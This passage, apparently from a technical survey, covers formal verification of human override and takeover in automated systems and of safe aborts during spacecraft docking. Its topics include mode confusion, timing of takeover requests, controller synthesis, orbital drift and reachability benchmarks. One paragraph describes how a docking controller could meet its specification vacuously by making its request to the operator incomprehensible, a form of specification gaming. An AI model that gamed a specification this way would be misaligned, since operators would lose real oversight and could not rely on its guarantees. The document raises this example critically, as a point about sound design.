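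Another fault was that the procedure gave different results depending on the state of the system when the operator began, and the operator was not told which starting states were valid. A free operator would have helped little in finding these problems, because they affect someone who is trying to follow instructions.

The findings about likelihood depend on the team's choice of error model and do not show how often crews make these mistakes. Wortelen and colleagues expected that studying some of the 38 questions in depth would also require simulations, expert reviews or trials with people.

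### An astronaut who changes plans

In 2005, Fisher and colleagues planned to use Brahms models to check people and robots together. Webster, Dennis and colleagues later did this in *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, for an astronaut and a rover at an outpost on the Moon or Mars. The astronaut can build, survey rocks, ask the rover to film, leave or return to the habitat, or dismiss the rover for a while. The rover helps or works alone, and it aborts its current activity if it detects that the astronaut has switched to something else.

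When the modelled astronaut considers an activity, they have a 25% chance of going ahead. This figure only serves to vary the simulations. The model checker follows both branches, so any value other than 0 or 100% gives the same result.

A 12-hour working day made the model too large, so the team cut it to five hours, reasoning that the remaining hours only repeated the same choices. They first confirmed that the modelled astronaut could choose each of the six activities, to guard against vacuous results. They then proved four properties of the rover, including that it eventually adopts the goal of helping whenever the astronaut decides to build something, and eventually starts sending video whenever the astronaut decides to leave the habitat. The checks each covered between 0.44 million and 1.5 million states and took at most 70 seconds.

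This is a completed check of the kind proposed in 2005, but none of its four formulas requires the rover to drop its old task by the next step. That property was on the original list and is the most direct test of override. "Eventually" also allows the camera to start after the astronaut has passed through the airlock, which is the dangerous part of leaving. In the model, the rover has a 100% chance of noticing a change of plan.

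Probabilities matter more when the question is how often something goes wrong. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) based their operator model on an existing model of people walking along a pavement, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. Tables assign a value to going left, right or straight on, depending on the distance and angle of the nearest objects, and a formula turns these values into probabilities. If two obstacles are equally near, the model does not specify which one the person reacts to, and the model checker checks both cases.

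Modelling this kind of operator takes a lot of computation. A model of a person alone on a 20 × 20 grid had about a million states. A model of a person and a robot sharing a smaller 8 × 8 grid had 16 million, and took more than 20 hours to build and three to analyse. Such models also need data, and docking provides little because crews rarely take over.

### Mode confusion in an autopilot

An operator can follow a procedure perfectly and still go wrong if they are mistaken about what the machine is doing. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that operators who lose track of the machine's current mode, a problem called mode confusion, may do the wrong thing or fail to do the right one.

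*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how a model checker can find such confusion. Its example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew, in a simulated MD-88 airliner, had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude on the autopilot, which armed altitude capture, a function that levels the aircraft off at the set altitude. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of levelling-off mode. Because altitude capture was no longer armed, nothing limited the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

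Rushby described the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as two state machines and ran them side by side. The autopilot has two variables: its pitch mode, which controls how the aircraft climbs or holds its height, and whether capture is armed. The mental model has only one, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the chosen altitude. In the pilot's mind, this changes only when they press the capture button or the aircraft reaches the altitude. The two machines agree as long as this equation holds (∨ means "or"):

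expects_level_off = (capture_armed ∨ pitch_mode = levelling_off)

The model checker searched for a reachable state that breaks the equation, and found one in 0.24 seconds.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects to level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing | No | No |
| The pilot arms capture | Climbing | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
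| The pilot adjusts the climb rate | Climbing | No | Yes |

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. When Rushby made that change, the checker found a new mismatch: a pilot who set the autopilot to hold the current height during the climb would disarm capture without expecting to. Rushby then changed the design so that holding height only suspends capture. The checker next found that pressing the capture button during levelling-off disarmed capture, although the aircraft continued to level off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the two machines then matched in all seven reachable states.

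The last change makes the pilot's expectation correct by removing an override. A pilot who wants to cancel the levelling-off must now change the pitch mode before the capture button will work. A check that only compares the machine with the pilot's mental model cannot detect this loss, so a verifier also needs to check that the override is available.

Nobody can inspect a pilot's mental model, so Rushby used a plausible one and did not claim that the autopilot model matched the real autopilot. The method can reveal likely surprises but does not prove that there are none. Designers can still use it to compare designs with little effort, and Rushby suggests applying it to training too, for example by checking an instruction manual against the machine it describes.

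Modeling a forgetful pilot takes only one more rule, which Rushby called "whoops" and which can flip what the pilot expects at any moment. With this rule added, the mismatches return at once. If a light shows whether capture is armed and the pilot looks at it before every action, the mismatches no longer occur at the moments when the pilot acts.

### An operator who thinks they are flying

The same method can test whether a cosmonaut could wrongly believe that the craft is under manual control. The docking model needs one more variable, for the cosmonaut's belief about who has authority. If the cosmonaut believes the agent is flying and presses the button, they believe from the next step that they have control. If they hand authority back, they believe that the agent has it. The property to check is G(belief = authority).

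If the program checks the button first, the cosmonaut is always right about who has control, and the checker reaches the same 32 combinations as before. If it checks phase completion first, the lost press leaves the cosmonaut believing they are flying, but moving the joystick does nothing.

This belief also changes the result for availability. The property held for the faulty program only because the person could keep the button down, and someone who thinks they already have control has no reason to do that. If the operator model allows a press only when the person believes the agent is flying, the craft can reach the station without another press, and availability fails.

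A craft that takes control back after a minute without joystick input can cause the same mistaken belief even if no press is lost. The cosmonaut has done nothing, so nothing prompts them to think that authority has changed. The MD-88 pilot had the same problem when the autopilot disarmed capture by itself. Rushby mentions Leveson's list of about 15 design features that tend to confuse operators, which includes mode changes the operator did not command.

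A lamp that follows the authority switch helps if the cosmonaut looks at it before each action. This was enough for Rushby's forgetful pilot, because the wrong expectation did no harm until the pilot acted on it. In docking, doing nothing can be just as harmful. A cosmonaut who thinks they are holding the craft still by hand may look away while the agent flies it closer. The model should also require regular glances at the lamp. If one step lasts a second, G F≤10 (belief = authority) limits a mistaken belief to ten seconds, during which a craft moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 2 metres.

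### Asking the person to take over

Many semi-autonomous systems do not leave it to the person to notice a problem, and ask for help when they need it. Alotaibi, Hoang and colleagues, in *Event-B Development of Modelling Human Intervention Request in Self-Driving Vehicle Systems*, offer a reusable model of such requests. Event-B is a formal language in which each event has conditions for when it may occur and effects on the model's variables. Provers then check that no event can break the rules the modeller has stated. The pattern has four events:

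1. **Request.** The car detects that it needs help, notes the time and sets a later time for the alarm. The waiting period can be any positive number.
2. **Tick.** The clock moves forward one unit, but it cannot pass the alarm time until the alarm has sounded.
3. **Notify.** The alarm sounds if the driver has not responded by the alarm time.
4. **Intervene.** The driver responds, either before or after the alarm, and the request ends.

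The condition on the clock ensures that the alarm is never late in the model, because time stops at the deadline until the alarm sounds. Engineers still have to show that the real software is fast enough.

Alotaibi and colleagues apply the pattern twice in a lane-centring system for cars, to the wait before the alarm and to the wait after it. If the driver still does not respond, the system sets a speed and steering angle that keep the car in its lane. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, has a similar sequence in which the driver has four seconds to react to a request, and after six seconds the car begins slowing to a stop.

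The proof that the car stays in its lane depends on two generous assumptions: that a driver who responds always steers correctly, and that the car remains safe while it waits for a response. In the model, the clock keeps running between the request and the response but the car's position does not change, whereas a real car on a motorway would travel about 300 m in ten seconds.

The printed pattern also contains a mistake. If the driver responds after the alarm comes on, the request ends but the alarm stays on. This contradicts the pattern's rule that the alarm is on only while a request is active. It would also block every later request, because a new one can start only when the alarm is off.

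### When the last useful warning comes

A docking craft can wait safely only after it has stopped. During an approach it keeps closing while the person reacts, so the warning has to come earlier. Suppose the craft is out of line with the port and must stop before contact. It is closing at v = 0.2 m/s, and its thrusters can slow it by a = 0.01 m/s². Stopping takes v/a = 20 seconds and v²/2a = 2 metres. If the person takes t seconds to react, the latest usable warning comes at a distance of

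d = v·t + v²/2a.

If the operator takes 15 seconds to react, the craft travels 3 m before it begins to brake, so the warning must come while the craft is still at least 5 m from contact.

| Reaction time | Distance covered while reacting | Latest usable warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 0.14 m | 2.14 m |
| 10 s | 2 m | 4 m |
| 15 s | 3 m | 5 m |
| 60 s | 12 m | 14 m |

Alotaibi and colleagues cite research on drivers for the two shortest times. A driver may need about 0.7 seconds after an audible alert to start steering by hand, but around ten seconds to turn their attention back to the road. The other two times are illustrative. The calculation leaves out orbital motion and any delay in the controls, and it has no safety margin.

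Speed matters even more than reaction time, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 0.4 m/s, the spacecraft travels 6 m during a 15-second reaction and another 8 m while braking, so the warning must come when it is at least 14 m away.

By the same figures, the computer must stop waiting if nobody has responded by the time the craft is 2 m away, because only immediate braking can then prevent contact. A designer could therefore have the computer issue the request at 5 m, sound a louder alarm ten seconds later at 3 m, and brake automatically at 2 m.

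### Warning early without asking too often

A request at 5 m gives the person just enough time if every estimate is right. Asking much earlier would be safer but would interrupt people for problems that often resolve themselves. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, Li, Sadigh and colleagues use software to find a compromise between the two. In synthesis, a program constructs a controller from the formulas it must satisfy, so nobody has to check the controller afterwards.

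Their controller has to meet four criteria:

- It decides whether to ask for help from what has happened so far, not from predictions.
- It asks as little as possible, taking into account both the chance that help is needed and the effort for the person.
- It warns at least T steps before a possible failure, where T is the person's response time.
- It works correctly until the warning and for another T − 1 steps.

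The software first tries to build a controller that needs no human help. If this is impossible, the surroundings, such as other cars, can force a failure. The software represents all the ways this could happen as a graph, with arrows leading from state to state and eventually to failure. It sets aside the states too close to failure for a warning to help.

It then gives each remaining arrow a weight and looks for the set with the lowest total weight that cuts every path to failure. An arrow has a higher weight if it is far from failure, because taking over there would keep the person busy for longer, and a lower weight if the surroundings had many other moves to choose from, because each move is then less likely. The controller calls the person when the surroundings make one of the moves in the chosen set.

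In the main example, a car has to keep another car in view while a third car may move between them. The third car can force a failure, so no fully automatic controller is possible. With T = 1, the software found three moves from the starting position that call for a warning, and the third car moves forward in each.

In docking, whether the warning comes early enough depends largely on how the designer defines failure. Suppose the warning comes three steps before failure (T = 3) and each step lasts five seconds, so the person has 15 seconds to take control. If failure means contact, the warning may come only 3 m out, and the person takes control as the craft hits the station. If failure means passing the last point at which braking still works, 2 m out, the warning comes at 5 m. The designer should therefore define failure as leaving the safe set, the states from which braking can still prevent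 contact.

Li and colleagues let the modelled person respond to the surroundings in any way, so their guarantee ends when the person takes over. It also does not cover a person who fails to take over. They suggest that the controller could signal to the driver when it can resume, but they leave the return of control to future work.

Assumptions about people cause a more general problem in synthesis. A specification of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is vacuously true when the assumption fails. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

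Similarly, a docking controller that has to prevent a collision only if the operator answers within 15 seconds could satisfy its specification by making the request impossible to understand. It could also stop trying to prevent the collision once 15 seconds have passed without an answer. Bloem and colleagues want controllers to help make assumptions true where they can, and to keep working as well as possible when an assumption fails. They advise being especially sceptical of assumptions about human operators. A docking computer that makes a clear request and brakes at 2 m, whether or not anyone has answered, follows this advice.

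### Strategies simple enough to follow

An availability proof shows that the person has a winning strategy, but that strategy may assign a different action to each of a thousand states. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) presents a tool for NatATL, a version of ATL that admits only simple strategies. The formula ⟨⟨person⟩⟩≤k p means that the person can enforce p with a strategy of size k or less.

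A strategy in NatATL is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. Its size is the number of symbols in all the conditions. In one example, a customer at a coffee machine selects a drink if there is no coffee, selection, payment or error, pays if a drink is selected, and otherwise waits. The first condition, ¬coffee ∧ ¬selected ∧ ¬paid ∧ ¬error, has 11 symbols and the other two have one each, so the size is 13.

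The tool tries the smallest strategies first. For each one, it deletes every move that the strategy rules out, then checks whether the property holds in the remaining model. The number of candidate strategies grows exponentially with k, so the method is practical only when k is small, but small strategies are also the ones that people are most likely to manage.

NatATL can express a difference that ordinary ATL cannot. In the earlier example of two computers with separate takeover buttons, the crew need the strategy "if the first computer is active, press the first button; otherwise press the second", which has size 2. If a single button worked for both computers, the crew could use "always press", which has size 1. When strategies are limited to size 1 (k = 1), availability therefore holds only in the single-button design.

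As in ATL, the modeller has to restrict the conditions to what the crew can see. Some strategies also require memory. For example, stopping the pump's initial dose takes two presses, so the person has to remember whether they have already pressed once. The tool handles this with conditions that refer to earlier states.

Counting symbols is a crude measure of difficulty. "If the lamp is red, press" and "if the lamp is red, fly back to the holding point by hand" have conditions of the same size, although the second action is harder. The logic also does not determine what value of k is realistic for a tired cosmonaut with 25 seconds until contact. Simulator sessions like those in which crews already practise manual docking could help to set it.

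## Semi-autonomous docking: verifying that an abort is safe

A spacecraft can obey an abort command immediately and still hit the station. The docking model with 40 combinations represents "retreat" only as a named phase, so proving that the craft enters this phase does not show where it goes. With its thrusters off, the craft coasts along an orbit that may pass through the station. To show that an abort is safe, a verifier has to add the craft's motion to the model.

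### Motion relative to the target

Engineers usually describe the last few kilometres of an approach from the target's point of view. The origin is the target's centre, and the axes turn with the target as it circles the Earth. The coordinate x is the chaser's height above the target, and y is its distance ahead of the target in the direction of travel. A chaser below the target has a negative x, and one behind it has a negative y. If the target's orbit is circular and the chaser is close by, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations give a good approximation of the motion:

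ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + F_x/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

One dot means velocity and two dots mean acceleration. F_x and F_y are the thruster forces in the x and y directions, m is the chaser's mass, and n is the target's angular speed in radians per second. For a station in low orbit, n is about 0.00113, so one orbit takes 2π/n = 5,560 seconds, or 93 minutes. Motion out of the orbital plane follows a separate equation and does not affect motion within the plane.

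The 3n²x term pushes a craft above the target further up and one below it further down. The 2n terms link the two directions, so a craft that moves forward drifts up, and a craft that moves up drifts back.

With the thrusters off, the equations have an exact solution. If the chaser starts at x₀ and y₀ with velocities ẋ₀ and ẏ₀, then after t seconds

x(t) = (4 − 3 cos nt)·x₀ + (1/n)·sin nt·ẋ₀ + (2/n)·(1 − cos nt)·ẏ₀

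y(t) = y₀ + 6·(sin nt − nt)·x₀ − (2/n)·(1 − cos nt)·ẋ₀ + (1/n)·(4 sin nt − 3nt)·ẏ₀

The angle nt is in radians. In a simple approach, the chaser is on the target's own orbit, d metres behind, and closes at v metres per second. Then x₀ and ẋ₀ are zero, and most of the terms disappear:

x(t) = (2v/n)·(1 − cos nt)

y(t) = −d + (v/n)·(4 sin nt − 3nt)

The forward speed is v·(4 cos nt − 3), which falls to zero when cos nt = 3/4. In low orbit this happens after 640 seconds, whatever the closing speed. By then the chaser has advanced 0.478·v/n metres. It then falls back, because the extra forward speed has put it on a slightly higher orbit, which takes longer to complete.

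### Three drifts after the thrusters stop

| Distance behind | Closing speed | What happens after thrust stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.1 m/s | The chaser advances 42 m in 640 s, then falls back |
| 100 m | 0.3 m/s | It passes 48 m above the target's centre after 379 s |
| 10 m | 0.05 m/s | It reaches the target after 208 s, only 2.4 m above its centre |

In the first case, the chaser advances at most 0.478 × 0.1/0.00113 = 42 m. It is then 58 m behind the target and 44 m above it. It never comes closer than about 66 m to the target's centre, and one orbit after the abort it is almost 1.8 km behind.

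At 0.3 m/s, the same formula gives an advance of 127 m, which is more than the 100 m available. The chaser passes above the target, turns back 27 m ahead of it, and passes above it again about eight minutes after the first pass, at a height of 238 m. Its closest distance from the target's centre is 34 m, shortly before the first pass, so it would miss a small satellite but might hit a station 100 m across.

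The third chaser is the slowest and the only one certain to be in danger. Without orbital effects, it would cover the 10 m in 200 seconds. Orbital effects delay it by only eight seconds and raise it by 2.4 m, so the two craft would touch if each is more than 2.4 m wide. The distance is too short for the chaser's path to bend far enough to prevent this.

### Where cutting thrust is enough

The chaser turns back before it reaches the target if 0.478·v/n is less than d, or equivalently if

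v < 2.09·n·d.

In low orbit this allows an approach speed of up to about 0.0024 m/s for every metre of distance, or 0.24 m/s at 100 m. A Soyuz makes contact at 0.1 to 0.3 m/s. A craft that approaches steadily at 0.1 m/s loses this protection 42 m out, and one that approaches at 0.3 m/s loses it 127 m out. Closer than that, an abort requires firing the thrusters. The rule treats both craft as points and ignores air drag and errors in speed, so a real mission would need an extra margin.

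*A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) follows NASA's convention for approaches to the ISS, which divides the approach in the same way. In the outer phase, the chaser must be passively safe, meaning that it will not hit the station even if it loses all its thrusters. Passively safe paths often do not exist near the station, so in the inner phase the chaser must be actively safe, meaning that it can still get away after a set number of thruster failures. The planner fixes this number when the inner phase begins.

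Active safety takes more checking. If up to two of a craft's 12 thrusters may fail, there are 79 cases, including the one with no failures. For each case, the verifier needs the set of states from which the craft can still avoid a collision using its remaining thrusters.

Passive safety also simplifies the override. The small, separate stop module described earlier did not suit a docking craft, because the craft must know the station's position to retreat. But on a passively safe path, the module only has to cut the thrusters.

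### Planning a path that is safe to abandon

An abort can come at any moment, so the planner has to check the drift from every point on the path. A claim of passive safety must also specify a keep-out zone and how long the spacecraft must stay outside it. For a swarm of spacecraft near the Moon, *Safe and Optimal N-Spacecraft Swarm Reconfiguration in Non-Keplerian Cislunar Orbits* (2025) requires the drift from each point to stay outside a keep-out zone at a series of later times. A path with 100 points and 100 later times for each gives 10,000 conditions, so the method keeps only the condition at the worst time for each point.

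Checking the drift only at separate times can miss a collision that happens between them. At 0.3 m/s, a chaser travels 18 m in a minute, which is more than the width of many satellites. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) avoids this problem by checking the drift continuously for one full orbit against a keep-out sphere with a radius of 25 m.

It also covers burns that stop partway, which matters because the crew may press the abort button during a burn. Suppose a chaser 100 m behind the target is braking from 0.3 to 0.1 m/s. If it completes the burn, it will coast forward 42 m before turning back, but if the abort cuts the burn off halfway, it will coast 85 m. A planner who checked only the speeds before and after the burn would miss every case in between.

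The equations of motion are approximations too, and they become more complicated outside near-circular orbits. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) plans a rendezvous on an elongated orbit around the Moon, replacing the true drift with a linear approximation that it refines repeatedly. The errors can be large near the Moon, so the paper's example places the rendezvous at the far end of the orbit.

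*Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) plans manoeuvres for the CAPSTONE 02 spacecraft and tests each plan against the full nonlinear motion. If the spacecraft would drift into the keep-out zone, the method assumes a larger burn error and plans again. The new path is safer but does not come as close to the target.

### Hybrid automata and reachable sets

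These planners produce one path at a time. Verification must determine whether a given controller is safe from every starting point in some region, no matter when an abort occurs. A model checker that lists states one by one cannot determine this, because position and speed can take infinitely many values.

A hybrid automaton combines the two kinds of model used so far. It has a finite number of modes, like the phases of the docking model, and in each mode differential equations determine how position and speed change. Each mode has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. Each transition between modes has a guard, a condition under which the system may take it. An urgent transition happens as soon as its guard is true. Other transitions may happen at any time while the guard is true, so they can represent a person who may press "abort" at any moment in some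 interval.

Reachability analysis follows all the possible runs at once. The program starts with a set of states, such as every position within 25 m of a planned starting point, and calculates where the set could be a short time later. The exact shape of the new set is usually too complicated to compute, so the program encloses it in a simpler, slightly larger shape. It then repeats the process up to a fixed time limit.

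If the enlarged sets never touch the unsafe region, no real run does either. If they do touch it, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the enlargement added. The engineer can then use smaller time steps or split the starting set into pieces.

### An abort study from 2017

Chan and Mitra (2017), in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*, applied this method to a 500 kg chaser approaching a target in geostationary orbit. The chaser starts about 900 m below the target and 400 m behind it, at rest, with an uncertainty of 25 m in each direction. The model has three modes:

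- **Proximity Operations A:** the chaser is 100 to 1,000 m from the target and approaching.
- **Proximity Operations B:** it is less than 100 m away and still approaching.
- **Passive:** the thrusters are off, whatever the distance.

The change from A to B is urgent and happens at 100 m. The change to the passive mode, which represents an abort or a loss of power, may happen at any moment between times t₁ and t₂. The study does not cover the last 10 m, where docking itself begins.

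In each approach mode, the thrust depends on the chaser's position and speed through fixed multipliers. Chan and Mitra chose these with a standard method, the linear quadratic regulator, which balances quick progress against heavy use of the thrusters. The method takes the mission's limits into account but does not guarantee that the chaser respects them, so they checked the limits separately:

| When | Limit |
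|---|---|
| Both approach modes | Thrust of at most 10 newtons in each direction |
| Within 100 m | The chaser stays inside a cone in which its sensors can see the target |
| Within 100 m | Speed of at most 5 cm/s |
| After an abort | The chaser stays out of a small box around the target's centre, whose corners are 0.1 m from the centre |

They used three tools to check about four and a half hours of flight. SpaceEx, an established program for linear systems, took a few seconds per property. C2E2, which can also handle nonlinear equations, took 5 to 10 minutes per property. SDVTool, their own program for linear systems, checked all 12 properties together in 30 seconds to 10 minutes.

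In the main example, the abort could come at any time between 120 and 125 minutes, when the chaser was within 100 m of the target. The calculated sets stayed within all the limits. Chan and Mitra then varied the starting position at a distance of about 1,000 m. A chaser that started almost directly below the target could safely abort later than one that started further to the side. If the chaser started in one region below and behind the target, an abort was not safe at any time.

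The window is limited to five minutes because C2E2 and SDVTool enclose all the states in which an abort could happen in a single shape. For a long window, that shape becomes so large that the spacecraft appears able to drift almost anywhere. A verifier can cover a longer period by checking many short windows one after another.

Passive flight was also difficult for C2E2, because the coefficients in its equations range from 1 down to about 0.00000002, and the error estimates can grow out of control. Chan and Mitra's nonlinear result leaves out the passive mode, so their evidence about aborts comes from the linear equations.

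The safety of an abort also depends on the orbit. A geostationary target orbits once a day, so n is only about 0.00007, about 15 times smaller than in low orbit. A chaser directly behind the target and closing at 5 cm/s would coast forward about 330 m before it turned back. A chaser within 100 m therefore may not turn back before reaching the target, and an abort is safe only if the chaser's path passes to one side of the target.

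### The same abort problem in 2026

The study became a benchmark for ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems without ranking the tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the linear version. Two tools, CORA and JuliaReach, took part. A dash means the tool has no result.

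| Abort may occur | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52 s | 1.1 s |
| At 120 minutes | 11 s | 1.2 s |
| Between 120 and 125 minutes | 17 s | 1.2 s |
| Between 120 and 145 minutes | 27 s | 1.8 s |
| At 240 minutes | 39 s | 108 s |
| Between 235 and 240 minutes | 67 s | – |
| Between 230 and 240 minutes | 71 s | – |
| Between 50 and 150 minutes | 120 s | – |
| At any time up to 240 minutes | 239 s | – |

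CORA can now check aborts at any time in the first four hours in a single run of about four minutes. The check follows the chaser only until minute 300, so it covers just one hour of drift after an abort at minute 240, while a full orbit takes 24 hours.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026) covers the nonlinear version, in which the abort may come at any time between 120 and 150 minutes and the target is a box 2 m wide. CORA solved it in 37 seconds, JuliaReach in 61 and DynIbex in 141, which supplies the nonlinear abort result that was missing in 2017. Ariadne, another reachability tool, did not finish because allowing the abort at any time in that window produced too many separate trajectories. The problem has been formally stated in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for the ACAS X proofs, but not yet proved.

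The original speed limit of 5 cm/s turned out to be impossible to meet. Both reports state that a counterexample violates it, and the competition now uses 5.5 cm/s. This conflicts with the 2017 result, unless the competition's model differs from the one Chan and Mitra checked. In either case, a proof is easier to trust when other people can run the model with other tools.

### How the size of the target changes the result

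The linear benchmark models the target as a box 20 cm wide. Chan and Mitra chose a similar size to allow for limited numerical precision, and note that real targets measure from about 1 m to 100 m. They add that a larger box of reasonable size would have made their main example unsafe.

The controller settings that Geretti and colleagues list allow a rough estimate of how closely the chaser passes the target after an abort. Within 100 m, the chaser covers about 3% of the remaining distance each minute, so it slows down as it gets closer. If its thrusters stop, it coasts past the target about 35 minutes later. During that time, orbital effects push it sideways, so it misses the target's centre by about 15% of its distance from the target at the abort.

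| Distance at the abort | Approximate miss |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 7.7 m |
| 20 m | 3.1 m |
| 10 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 m | 0.3 m |

An abort at 2 m is safe for a target that is a 20 cm box, but for a round target with a radius of 5 m, an abort is safe only if it happens more than about 33 m away. By the same calculation, the chaser is about 10 m from the target's centre after three hours and 2 m away after four. In the final hour of the competition's longest abort window, the chaser would therefore already have docked with any real station or collided with it. The result shows how powerful the tools have become, but a mission team would have to repeat the check with the real dimensions of both craft.

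### Abort, hold, retreat and takeover

The benchmark covers only an abort that cuts the thrusters. Other crew commands lead to different motion and need different proofs.

| Command | What the craft does | What a verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Abort by cutting thrust | Coasts | From every state the approach can reach, the drift stays outside the keep-out zone for the stated time, even if the abort interrupts a burn |
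| Hold | Brakes and waits | The craft stops in time, can stay where it is for as long as the hold lasts, and drifts clear if its thrusters fail while it waits |
| Retreat | Fires its thrusters to move away | The burn works despite the assumed failures, and the path is clear during the burn and for the stated time afterwards |
| Manual takeover | Follows the person's commands | The craft is still in the safe set for manual flight when the person begins to steer |

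A hold can be less safe than it looks, because a craft can stay still without thrust only at certain points. Under the equations, a craft that stops exactly on the target's orbit stays there. If it stops 100 m behind the target but 5 m lower, it needs thrust to stay in place. If the thrusters then fail, it drifts forward and passes 35 m beneath the target's centre 48 minutes later. Two craft in the same "hold" phase can therefore carry very different risks.

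A retreat can also go wrong after it seems to have worked. Suppose the chaser, 10 m behind the target and closing at 0.05 m/s, brakes and then backs away at the same speed. It moves away for almost 11 minutes, until it is 31 m behind. But backing away has put it on a lower and faster orbit, so it then comes forward again. About 20 minutes after the burn, it passes 72 m below the target's centre, still inside the 200 m keep-out sphere that surrounds the ISS.

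If the chaser backs away at 0.5 m/s instead, it passes about 640 m below the target but uses more propellant. It can also stop its forward motion and push itself upwards. At 0.05 m/s, this sends it round a loop that reaches 187 m behind the target and returns to the starting point after one orbit, so ground controllers have about an hour and a half to plan the next burn. In all of these retreats, the craft moves steadily away for the first ten minutes, so a verifier who checked only that period would not see how close it later comes to the target.

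The formula "abort → X retreat" therefore needs a second property covering what happens after the retreat begins. Here "clear" means that the craft is outside the keep-out zone, and G≤T means "at every moment for the next T seconds". An abort that begins outside the zone should satisfy G(abort → G≤T clear). An abort that begins inside the zone cannot satisfy this because the craft is not yet clear. In that case, the craft must never touch the station, and it must leave the zone within a stated time and then stay out for T seconds.

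For a manual takeover, the verifier must also account for the person's reaction time. If the thrusters are off during the handover, the craft follows its drift path while the person gets ready. On the first of the three drifts, the person would have no time limit. On the third, the craft would arrive in three and a half minutes, and the person would have to start braking before then.

A supervisor on the ground may not have a joystick. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) presents in full the satellite project described earlier, in which the person overrides the learned controller by sending scripted commands. A script fires the thrusters in a set order, so it may be safe from one position and dangerous from another. The verifier has to check each script from every state in which it could take effect, including those the craft can reach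 while the command is on its way.

Hobbs and colleagues also found that agents trained with an automatic safety filter came to rely on it in risky situations, instead of learning to behave safely themselves, unless the training penalised them each time the filter stepped in. A person who takes over from an agent that relies on the filter may find the craft closer to danger than its smooth record suggests.

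### Learned docking controllers

Chan and Mitra's controller is a short formula. A neural network is harder to verify, because the program has to follow a whole set of states through hundreds of artificial neurons, and the enlargement adds up with every control step. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, include a docking problem with a network that has two layers of 256 neurons. For 40 seconds, the speed must stay within

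v ≤ 0.2 + 2n·r,

where r is the distance from the target in metres and n is 0.001027. No tool has solved the problem. In simulations the controller appears to respect the limit, but CORA's estimate of where the craft could be grew far beyond anything in the simulations. JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of starting speeds. The original range leaves very little room. From the nearest corner of the starting region, the chaser may begin at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate breaks it.

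A solution would still not show that an abort is safe. The second term of the speed limit, 2n·r, almost matches 2.09·n·d, the rule for a chaser that turns back by itself. The extra 0.2 m/s makes it possible to dock in a reasonable time, but it means the limit no longer ensures that the chaser will turn back. At 10 m, the limit allows 0.22 m/s, ten times the speed at which a craft directly behind the target would drift back.

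Other speed limits are looser still. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a docking controller with a certificate that it obeys a speed limit and docks within a calculated time from each of its planned starting points. The limit is 0.2 m/s plus 0.5 m/s for every metre of distance, which allows about 5 m/s at 10 m. A craft that braked at 0.01 m/s² would need 1,250 m to stop from that speed. The certified controller may fly much more slowly than the limit allows, but we can't learn anything useful from the speed limit alone about what happens if someone interrupts it.

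When a check fails, engineers must find the decision at fault, which may have come long before the collision. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), describes a way to find and change it. Their controller divides the possible positions and speeds into cells and takes one fixed action in each. The program calculates the reachable states step by step. When some lead to an unsafe state, it searches for a different action in the cell involved. If no action helps, the mistake happened earlier, so the program goes back one step and tries again.

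When the method shows that no available action from a state is safe, it adds that state to a list and treats it as unsafe from then on. Once it finds changes that work together, it alters the controller only in the cells those changes affect. If the search fails, it reports "unknown". Kresse and colleagues used the method to repair controllers for three tasks, including a two-dimensional docking task.

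The method could also make a learned controller safe to interrupt. The engineer would also count as unsafe every state from which the craft would drift into the keep-out zone with its thrusters off. The program would then have to find a controller that avoids those states wherever passive safety is possible. Close to the port, where passive safety is not possible, the unsafe states would be those from which a retreat would fail.

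Calculating such sets directly is impossible for a full model of a docking craft, which has 13 variables for position, speed, orientation and rotation. A grid with 51 values for each variable would have about 10²² points. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) instead trains a neural network to estimate the states from which the craft can still dock without a collision. In 500 simulated approaches, the resulting controller succeeded 99.2% of the time and took 16 milliseconds to choose each action. A conventional method that plans ahead by optimisation succeeded 83% of the time and took more than 12 seconds per action.

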